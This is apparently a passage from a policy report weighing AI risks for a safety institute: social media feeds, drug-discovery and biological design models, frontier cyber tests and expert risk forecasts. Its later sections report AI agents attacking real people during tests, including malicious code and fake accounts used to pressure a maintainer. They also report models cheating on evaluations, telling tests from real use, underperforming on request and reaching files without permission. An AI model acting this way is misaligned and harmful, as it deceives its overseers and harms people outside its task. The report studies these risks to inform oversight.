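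The mission mainly criticised Facebook for the content it hosted and for being slow to remove it. Amnesty International went further in 2022 and argued that Meta's algorithms had promoted hatred of the Rohingya because it drew engagement. That is plausible, because a feed that favours posts with many comments can show a call for revenge to many people who don't follow its author.

No one can measure how much difference Facebook's ranking of posts made in Myanmar, because no one can observe what would have happened if the feed had been chronological. A chronological feed would still have left other problems in place. Hostility to the Rohingya was decades old, the army planned and carried out the attacks, and military personnel ran fake accounts to spread propaganda. Facebook also had very few moderators who could read Burmese.

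Experiments on American users can't settle the matter either, although Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ranking algorithm doubles the chance that a user joins a violent mob, from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000. In a trial with 10,000 users, researchers would expect nobody in either group to join one. In a country with 20 million users, the algorithm would lead 200 more people to join. A trial that finds no effect therefore can't rule out a deadly one, though it isn't evidence of one.

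### Small effects and billions of users

The most common reply to small average effects is that they add up to a large effect across a billion people. Sometimes this is right. In 2010, researchers showed 61 million American Facebook users messages encouraging them to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, or one in every thousand who saw it. A further 280,000 voted because a close friend had seen it. Together, those 340,000 votes could decide a close election. The message was not a ranking algorithm, but it shows that a platform can have a large total effect even when its average effect on each person is tiny.

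Haidt and Rausch applied similar reasoning to depression. On the questionnaire they used, well-being scores average about 51 with a standard deviation of about 7, and a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people score below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations, roughly the benefit in trials of cutting back, would reduce that share by about a third, to 5%, even though few individuals would notice the change.

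The result of Haidt and Rausch's calculation depends heavily on the effect size used. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combined an experiment that paid people in France to leave Facebook during the 2022 election with earlier studies, and found an average gain in well-being of only 0.05 standard deviations. The table shows the result with that figure, and with a benefit that doesn't reach the people who need it most.

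| Benefit of cutting back | Share below the line | Fewer cases per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 0 |
| 0.05 standard deviations for everyone | 7.0% | 7 |
| 0.22 standard deviations for everyone | 5.0% | 27 |
| 0.22 on average, but nothing for those below the line | 7.7% | 0 |

Haidt and Rausch estimate that 39 million American teenagers use social media. Across that group, the second row would mean about 270,000 fewer cases and the third about a million. Either reduction would matter a great deal, but the final row is also possible, and we can't tell from an average which row is right. Trials that recruit distressed young people are more useful here. In one that Haidt and Rausch described, with 220 distressed participants aged 17 to 25, those told to limit their use to an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious. This is evidence against the final row, though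 it comes from a single small trial.

Multiplying a small effect by a large population also multiplies any error in the estimate. If volunteers report feeling 0.05 standard deviations better only because they expect to, the calculation will include hundreds of thousands of cures that never happened. And some small effects don't add up to a serious harm. If a hundred million people each feel 1.5 degrees colder towards their political opponents, that isn't equivalent to even one death unless it tips an election or starts a riot. Anyone who argues from scale has to name the threshold that small changes could push people or institutions across.

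A trial can also underestimate an algorithm's effect, because it changes the feed for a few people while everyone around them carries on as before. Stray and colleagues expected a bigger effect if a platform changed its algorithm for all users, since politicians and journalists would have less reason to post outrage. Haidt and Rausch similarly argued that teenagers lose touch with their friends if they quit an app on their own. They cited a survey in which American students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month, but would have paid to leave it if most of their fellow students left too.

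Such effects on whole societies are possible, but that doesn't justify assuming they are large. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020. It was rising long before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest in the groups least likely to be online. Other countries with the same platforms have not followed the same path. Recommender systems' ranking may have added to American polarisation, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

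### How severe the harm is

The evidence that feeds cause harm is weaker for more serious harms. Randomised experiments support a small effect on political opinions and a smaller one on hostility. They also support a modest effect of social media on depression, but don't show how much of it comes from ranking. For mass violence, the worst outcome, there is a credible mechanism and a terrible example, but no estimate of how much the algorithm contributed.

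On this evidence, recommender systems do some harm, but they don't cause every harm on social media. Their ordinary effect on a typical adult seems slight. The strongest concerns are about the teenagers who use these apps most heavily, the children whom strangers contact, and countries where a few thousand enraged people can start a massacre. An institute that studied feeds by measuring the average American user would miss these harms.

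Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from outside researchers' lack of access to platforms. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that platforms routinely run large experiments on their users but seldom disclose them, while outsiders have to work with browser extensions or wait for an invitation. Meta ran an experiment on well-being in 2020. People who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to company documents that Haidt and Rausch quoted. Meta called off further work, and the public learned of the result five years later through a lawsuit.

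## What is at stake with drug-discovery AI and biological design models

A social media company can change what a billion people see within hours. A molecule proposed by drug-discovery AI normally needs years of testing before it becomes a medicine, and most never get that far. A government therefore has less reason to worry about bad medicines from these models than about harmful social media feeds. It has more reason to worry that somebody will use a model to design a poison or a pathogen, because an attacker would skip the testing.

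### From a computed molecule to a patient

Turning one of a model's proposals into a medicine usually takes five stages:

1. Chemists make the molecule and test it on proteins and cells. Many proposals fail here because the molecule doesn't attach to its target.
2. Researchers give it to animals, to look for toxic effects and to estimate a safe first dose for people.
3. The company asks a regulator for permission to start human trials. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to object.
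4. Doctors run the trials in three phases. The first tests safety in a few dozen people, the second looks for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients, and the third compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands.
5. The regulator reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the drug. Doctors and companies continue to report side effects afterwards.

Developing a new drug often takes more than a decade and costs billions of dollars, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a research review. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval.

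Rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, is among the most advanced drugs that AI helped to design. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, published a phase 2 trial in 2025 in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose slightly among those on the highest dose, while some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Doctors run trials to find such effects, and can find them whether a chemist or a program designed the molecule.

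Safety checks on new drugs sometimes fail. In 2006 six healthy men in London suffered organ failure after taking the first human doses of an antibody that had looked safe in monkeys. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Neither drug came from AI, and both cases are reasons to test all medicines better.

An AI's proposal can reach patients in fewer steps when it is a new use for an approved drug, as with Robin's proposal for ripasudil. In many countries a doctor can legally prescribe an approved medicine for a disease that the regulator never considered. Doctors already know the drug's main side effects, but they may have no evidence that it works for the new disease.

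### What medicines regulators ask of AI evidence

AI becomes a greater risk to patients when a company uses it to replace one of the checks, for example by predicting a drug's toxicity instead of testing it on animals. In *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the FDA counted more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023.

The FDA proposed a seven-step procedure for such evidence in its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). Suppose a company wants a model to choose which trial volunteers can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital overnight. The company would first state that question and define the model's role in answering it. Next it would assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision rests on the model and how serious a mistake would be. Here the risk is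 high if no doctor reviews the model's choice and a side effect could kill. The company would then plan suitable tests, run them, record the results and any departures from the plan, and decide whether the model is good enough for that role. If it isn't, the company could add other evidence or give the model a smaller role.

The draft does not bind companies and expressly excludes AI used in drug discovery. The same is true of the ten principles that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published jointly in *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), which cover evidence from laboratory and animal studies onwards. The two agencies ask companies to document their data, monitor models for declining performance, and assess "the complete system including human-AI interactions". The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted similar measures for AI products in general.

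These principles are not formal guidance either, though Bleifer (2026), in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, expects them to shape future rules. The European Union's AI Act adds little. *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, says that most uses of AI across a medicine's life cycle will fall outside the act's requirements for high-risk systems.

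If the only concern is the safety of the medicine, drug-discovery AI is one of the clearest cases for leaving a narrow system to a sector regulator. A drug regulator can judge the molecule directly, and it has staff who understand toxicology and the legal power to demand the data. A safety institute that tested the molecule generator would learn how often its proposals fail, which the company will find out in the laboratory anyway. Epic's sepsis alarm, by contrast, reached hospital wards without anything like the trials required of a new drug.

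### The generator that looked for poisons

In 2021 the organisers of a security conference in Switzerland asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to talk about how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company had a model that generated molecules and penalised toxic ones. Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed it to favour toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). Some were known chemical weapons and others were new, according to a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

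Urbina and colleagues began with a thought experiment and ended with what they called a computational proof. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a statement from a co-author's university, described the paper as a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies. The study showed that people who already run a drug-discovery model can redirect it with very little effort, and that a developer with entirely good intentions can still build something useful to people who want to poison others.

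But the researchers did not make any of the new molecules, so nobody knows how many are as toxic as the model predicted, or whether a chemist could make them at all. The number 40,000 is also less alarming than it sounds, because an attacker would have to pick a few candidates, make them and test them, which is the slow part of drug discovery too. The attacker's task is easier than a drug developer's in one respect, because a medicine has to be safe as well as effective.

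von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, mocked the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons "as if we didn't already have enough of them". History gives this some support. When the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, it used sarin, which German chemists had discovered in the 1930s. The cult was not short of ideas for poisons. A new agent might still be worse in some ways, since doctors could find it harder to recognise and treat, but the study gives no estimate of how much it would help an attacker.

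Evidence on chemical weapons remains thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones.

### From molecules to genomes

Biological risks get more attention partly because a pathogen can spread from person to person, while a poison harms only those exposed to it. Biological design models have also advanced quickly. The non-profit Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2 on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. Researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked when made in the laboratory.

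Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no published study had yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. They distinguished predicting a protein's shape from the harder task of designing a protein that works, and from the still harder task of designing a whole genome. Even a working genome isn't necessarily dangerous. To cause a pandemic, a virus would have to multiply in human cells, pass between people and make them ill, among other things. A later analysis of AI-designed phages, which don't infect people, found that the working ones stayed close to known viruses.

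The most systematic attempt to rank these tools is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in 2025. Its researchers found more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and chose 57 of the most advanced for detailed assessment. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results:

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
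|---|---|---|
| Red: high concern | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: needs case-by-case follow-up | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source, so anyone could download them. The researchers found no correlation between how much a tool might aid misuse and how freely its developers shared it, which suggests developers were not holding back the riskier ones.

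The ratings are judgements about what each tool could contribute, and they don't measure an attacker's chance of success. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) recommends urgent testing of the priority tools, including attempts to misuse them under controlled conditions. Until someone runs those tests, a Red rating is a good reason to examine a tool but a weak reason to ban it.

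### Few models have safeguards

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. The research group included frontier language models as well as specialised ones, and recorded what their developers had documented:

| | Share with documented safeguards |
|---|---|
| Frontier language models | 95% |
| All other models | 1.4% |
| All 1,196 models | 3.2% |

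By this count, fewer than 20 of the specialised models had any safeguards. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes an earlier version of the dataset, in which fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had them. The two versions cover different models, so they can't show a trend, but neither is evidence that safeguards are common.

The 1.4% figure overstates the gap. Most of these models do harmless things, such as predicting whether a molecule will attach to a cancer protein, and don't need safeguards. Villalobos and Atanasov found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. A better measure would be the share of dangerous models that have working safeguards, but Epoch AI did not assess whether any of the safeguards worked.

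Existing safeguards for biological design models are often fragile. A chatbot can refuse a request because the request is in words, but most biological design models take in sequences or structures, which don't show the user's purpose. Chan and colleagues therefore concluded that protection has to come mainly from outside the model. Developers can leave dangerous data out of training, restrict who uses the model or check what it produces. The developers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect humans, but other researchers later recovered a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further.

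Some of the best protection therefore comes after the design stage, before there is a physical product. People who design DNA sequences usually order the DNA from a company, and many of these companies check orders for dangerous sequences. Researchers have found weaknesses in these checks, reported them privately and helped to improve detection. At a meeting in London in April 2026, the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for countries to coordinate this screening, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). In August, RAND researchers proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological weapons and called the risk potentially catastrophic but manageable, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). A government can fund better DNA screening without having its safety institute test any models.

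### Why this case troubles both sides

An engineered pandemic is among the main fears of people who would put frontier models first, so by their own reasoning, a remit limited to general-purpose models leaves out some of the systems that matter most. Anderljung and colleagues thought existing law could deal with anyone who trains a narrow model to find poisons or pathogens. The Urbina study weakens that argument, because Collaborations Pharmaceuticals trained its model to find medicines, and the danger came from a later change that any capable user could have made. A court could punish a user who made such a change to plan an attack, but it would struggle to blame the developer.

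Biological design models are also a hard case for those who would give priority to AI already in use. No known attack has involved such a model, so by their standard these models should rank below exam-grading software. If they make an exception because the worst case is so severe, they accept the kind of reasoning about remote dangers that the signatories of the 2023 open letter criticised. However, their argument that safety depends on the setting does apply to these models. Chan and colleagues rated protein design a moderate risk by itself and a higher one when the user can also obtain DNA or run an automated laboratory.

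Another argument for putting frontier models first is that many products are built on one model, and that also applies here. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's database is adapted from an existing model, and 58 of them build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. An institute that tested a few of these base models would learn something about dozens of others.

General-purpose models are also starting to do this work. Anthropic's Claude has designed proteins that attached to their targets in laboratory tests. AI agents can also operate specialised biological tools for a user. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining the two may create risks that neither poses to the same degree alone. This is a further reason to test them together.

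### How thresholds miss narrow models

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most dangerous AI need a test that companies can apply to their own models. Most have chosen general capability, the computing power used in training, or the size of the developer, all of which work badly for biological models.

Evo 2 is a useful example because it is one of the largest biological models. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a model) and every unit of training data. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from about nine trillion DNA letters:

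6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a fifth of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ in California's 2024 bill. Most biological models are far smaller. Epoch AI found values between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ for those whose developers report enough to make an estimate.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 allowed for this. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Peppin, 2025). Applying the lower threshold to all AI would have covered many ordinary language models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

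The table applies these rules to Evo 2 and to a molecule generator like the one in the Urbina study. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested the last rule.

| Rule | Covers Evo 2? | Covers a small company's molecule generator? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose and as capable as the best models (British definition, 2023) | No | No |
| General-purpose, over 10²⁵ operations (EU AI Act) | No | No |
| Over 10²⁶ operations (US order) | No | No |
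| Mainly biological sequence data, over 10²³ operations (US order) | Yes | No |
| Developer spends over $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research | No, for the Arc Institute | No |

Even the American order would have missed the molecule generator, which used little computing power and learned from chemical structures instead of biological sequences.

A rule based on revenue has the same weakness as one based on research spending. Universities produce most published biological models, and many of the other developers are small companies. A law that applied only to firms with revenue above, say, $500 million would cover Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, but not a university group that released a similar model.

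Lowering a compute threshold further wouldn't solve the problem. Epoch AI thinks that progress in biological AI depends more on the amount and quality of data than on computing power. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) argued that the type of data used to train a model is closely tied to its capabilities, including dangerous ones. Lawmakers could therefore use training data as the trigger, for example by requiring an assessment of any model trained on certain data about human viruses, however small the model was.

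Such a rule would also cover useful work, because vaccine researchers need the same data. But Epoch AI counted only 38 models trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. An official could review that many, and would probably find most of them harmless. Enforcement would be harder, since a developer could train a model privately on data that is already public.

### Which institutes include them

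DSIT included dangerous narrow systems in the British institute's scope in 2023. The American institute asked the public in October 2024 how developers of chemical and biological models assess and reduce the risk of misuse. Its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is responsible for evaluating AI risks involving biological and chemical weapons. In Europe, the AI Office's duties under the AI Act concern general-purpose models, so they don't cover most biological design models.

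Australia's institute could take these models on as an upstream risk, but neither of its first two projects deals with them. A small team could handle the 13 Red tools, which are fewer than half the number of models the British institute has tested. The team would need biologists, however, and the Australian institute looked for experience with frontier systems when hiring its first research scientists.

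## How strong the evidence is for severe risk from frontier models

Hiring frontier specialists first makes sense if frontier models could soon do severe harm. Many people doubted this until recently, including the California Assembly committee that called the risk speculative and remote in May 2025. Since then, frontier models have broken into well-protected simulated networks, and AI agents have tried to attack real people during tests. There is now strong evidence that these models have dangerous abilities, at least in computer security, but much less evidence that they have caused severe harm.

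Most tests measure only what a model can do. For an ability to cause damage, somebody has to misuse the model or the model has to misbehave on its own, and both the model's safeguards and the victim's defences have to fail.

### Breaking into a simulated network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest public record of such tests. In early 2023, the best models could complete security tasks that take a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take an expert more than an hour, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In 2026, AISI reported that it was doubling every few months.

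AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. Its designers did not plant an attack route for the models to find. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no passwords, and had to take control of the research systems. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours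 and cost $168.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, listed the conditions of the test, most of which made the attack easier:

| Condition in the test | How a real attack might differ |
|---|---|
| AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards | A member of the public would have to get around them |
| Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to the attack | Security staff might notice the intruder and shut it out |
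| A setup error in a router let the models pose as machines inside the network | They would first have to break into an outward-facing machine |
| One Windows protection was off, and the software had no updates from September 2026 or later | A well-run network might have both |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems | The attack could be harder or easier |

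On the other hand, AISI thought that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results.

The lack of active defenders may matter most. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares the model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model scored 100% at finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%, but its evasion score barely changed, from 51% to 52%. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A company whose staff watch the network around the clock may therefore be much safer than Zero Energy was.

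The missing safeguards are a less reassuring caveat. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI watches accounts it considers high-risk, so this is only a rough guide.

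An attacker can also download an open model and remove its safeguards. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model that matches GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills within about half a year of Astra's release.

### Attacks on real organisations

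Real-world attacks rose later than test scores. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security updates at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Burnham gave MPs his figures for November less than a week later.

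The NCSC also said that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that their tools did not let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't do without them. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. There were more intrusions, but they were of a familiar kind and not the catastrophic cyberattacks that Anderljung and colleagues had warned about.

This supports the frontier-first view in one way, because AISI's tests had shown the trend in cyber skills well before the attacks increased. But the NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Many of the models used in attacks are therefore probably some way behind the frontier. An institute that stopped studying a model once better ones appeared could do so just as criminals started using it.

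### Help with biology

The biological evidence is harder to interpret. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs scored an average of 38%, and by 2025 the best models scored up to about 61%. AISI also asked people without scientific training to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10 in 100 people would succeed with only the internet, about 34 in 100 would succeed with a model.

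Even with a feasible plan and good written advice, a novice still needs considerable practical skill to make a virus. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Only 5.2% of those with access to language models completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The group with language models did somewhat better at individual steps, such as growing cells. Few people finished in either group, so the trial can't rule out a useful effect, and today's models are better than the ones it tested.

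In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that several developers had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. They also thought it was hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and equipment, still held attackers back. Nobody has publicly reported a biological attack that depended on a chatbot, so the case for severe biological risk rests on tests of models' knowledge and planning, and on how much harm a single successful attack could do.

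### Agents that attacked strangers

To evade human control, a model would need certain abilities and would have to use them against its developers' wishes. Until late 2025, there was good evidence only of the abilities. Between 2023 and 2025, models' success rate in AISI's simplified tests of self-replication (copying themselves to other computers) rose from 5% to 60%. Some models could also deliberately underperform in a test when told to. AISI had seen no model spontaneously attempt to replicate itself or underperform.

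However, Bengio and colleagues reported that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass a safety institute's evaluations and still be dangerous. In July 2026 AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Later that month, AISI's own tests went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff had deliberately given AI agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what the agents could do. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

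In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software to reach the people who use it. AISI (2026) said the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm to anyone.

The agent may have mistaken the maintainer for part of the hacking challenge AISI had set it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

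The same summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests. Martin noted that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. That suggests careless security and persistent agents more than extraordinary skill.

These incidents are direct evidence that frontier agents sometimes act against strangers without permission. They are weaker evidence about everyday use, because hacking tests with the filters off encourage aggressive behaviour. The OpenAI agent that reached non-public Medicare files in June is more informative about everyday use, because it was researching medicine spending and nobody had asked it to attack anything. It did far less damage than a criminal might have done.

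### What 272 experts expected

A government can't learn from tests how likely a catastrophe is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI specialists from 37 countries that question between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. In this study, 214 people completed all three rounds.

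The survey covered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. For example, an expert who thought a risk would probably do moderate damage might put 60 points on the middle level and 10 on "catastrophic". The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI-specific measures, and then assuming that both would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

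These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

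The order within the top five means little, because their average severity differed by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new measures, and five stayed above 10% even with practical measures. Two of those five, environmental harm and inequality, are missing from the table because their average severity was lower.

The researchers defined "catastrophe" unusually broadly, as an outcome involving more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm to a whole civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, so a wave of ransomware that killed nobody could count as a catastrophe on this scale. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.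 In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, the study's corresponding author, described the result as at least a 10% chance of mass death, huge financial losses or the collapse of democracy and civil rights. That figure is the chance of any of these outcomes, not of mass death alone.

The study also ranked risks, not types of system, so it doesn't show that chatbots deserve priority over recommender systems. A narrow model for biological design could have dangerous capabilities, and a recommender system could spread false information. When the experts named their three greatest concerns, 21.6% chose "loss of consensus reality", a category that includes filter bubbles, and the same share chose dangerous capabilities.

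The experts' answers about responsibility support the frontier-first view more strongly. For nearly all 24 risks, they said that developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, were highly or primarily responsible for reducing the risk. Saeri and colleagues added that because one model can assist with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, a safeguard on the model could reduce several risks at once. Their argument concerns where to intervene, and the experts didn't estimate how well any particular safeguard would work or compare the harm done by different products.

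In November 2025, while the survey's third round was under way, Noetel and Saeri both publicly argued that Australia's institute should focus on frontier models. Their study therefore isn't independent confirmation of that advice. This doesn't make the survey's answers wrong, and the two have published their data for others to check.

### Reasons to doubt the forecasts

The choice of experts may have raised the estimates. Saeri and colleagues recruited people who work on the harms of AI, and people who think those harms are exaggerated are less likely to study them for a living. Of the 826 people they invited through channels they could track, 163 took part. Others volunteered, and the researchers acknowledged that such volunteers may worry more than their colleagues.

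The numbers are also strikingly high when put together. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85, or 85%

Saeri and colleagues warned against reading the results this way because the risks overlap. A single cyberattack could count under several headings, which would make the true combined figure lower. But a sceptic can reasonably ask whether each expert considered what the estimates implied together.

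Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments gave much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Much of that gap could come from how the tournaments defined a catastrophe, since one counted only events that killed 800 million people or more. Saeri and colleagues also noted that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than do superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting near-term events.

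Neither AI specialists nor superforecasters have a good record of predicting AI. OpenAI delayed the release of its full GPT-2 model in 2019 because it feared misuse, and published it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of any. Other forecasts underestimated AI's progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This is a good reason not to rely on the superforecasters' low estimates of danger, but predicting what AI can do is a different skill from predicting how much harm people will do with it.

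Narayanan and Kapoor made a more general objection in a 2025 essay, which described AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity or the internet. They think its effects will arrive over decades, because companies and public bodies must reorganise their work before they can use it widely. On this view, laboratory test scores are weak evidence of a model's power in the world, and defenders will have time to adapt. They had earlier argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no established theory to calculate from.

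Recent events give them some support. AI also helps defenders, and the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC still thinks basic security measures work.

But slow adoption doesn't protect everyone equally. A hospital may need months to approve and install a defensive tool, while a criminal gang can start using a new model within hours. Dave Chismon of the NCSC similarly warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. If he is right, the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could make the next few years more dangerous.

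In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) separated the risks by how much evidence there was for each. They judged that criminal misuse, false information and failures of critical systems had already caused harm. They thought the conditions that might trigger a catastrophe were still poorly understood, and recommended testing models for dangerous abilities before release. A government can accept that advice without believing any particular forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund research that reduces uncertainty about AI's risks, and a careful test of a frontier model can reduce that uncertainty whether or not the result is alarming.

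### Harm to people who use chatbots

Chatbots built on frontier models also harm people now, in ways unrelated to weapons or hacking. More than a third of people in Britain have used AI for emotional support or social contact, according to AISI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and discouraged him from asking his family for help. OpenAI denies responsibility.

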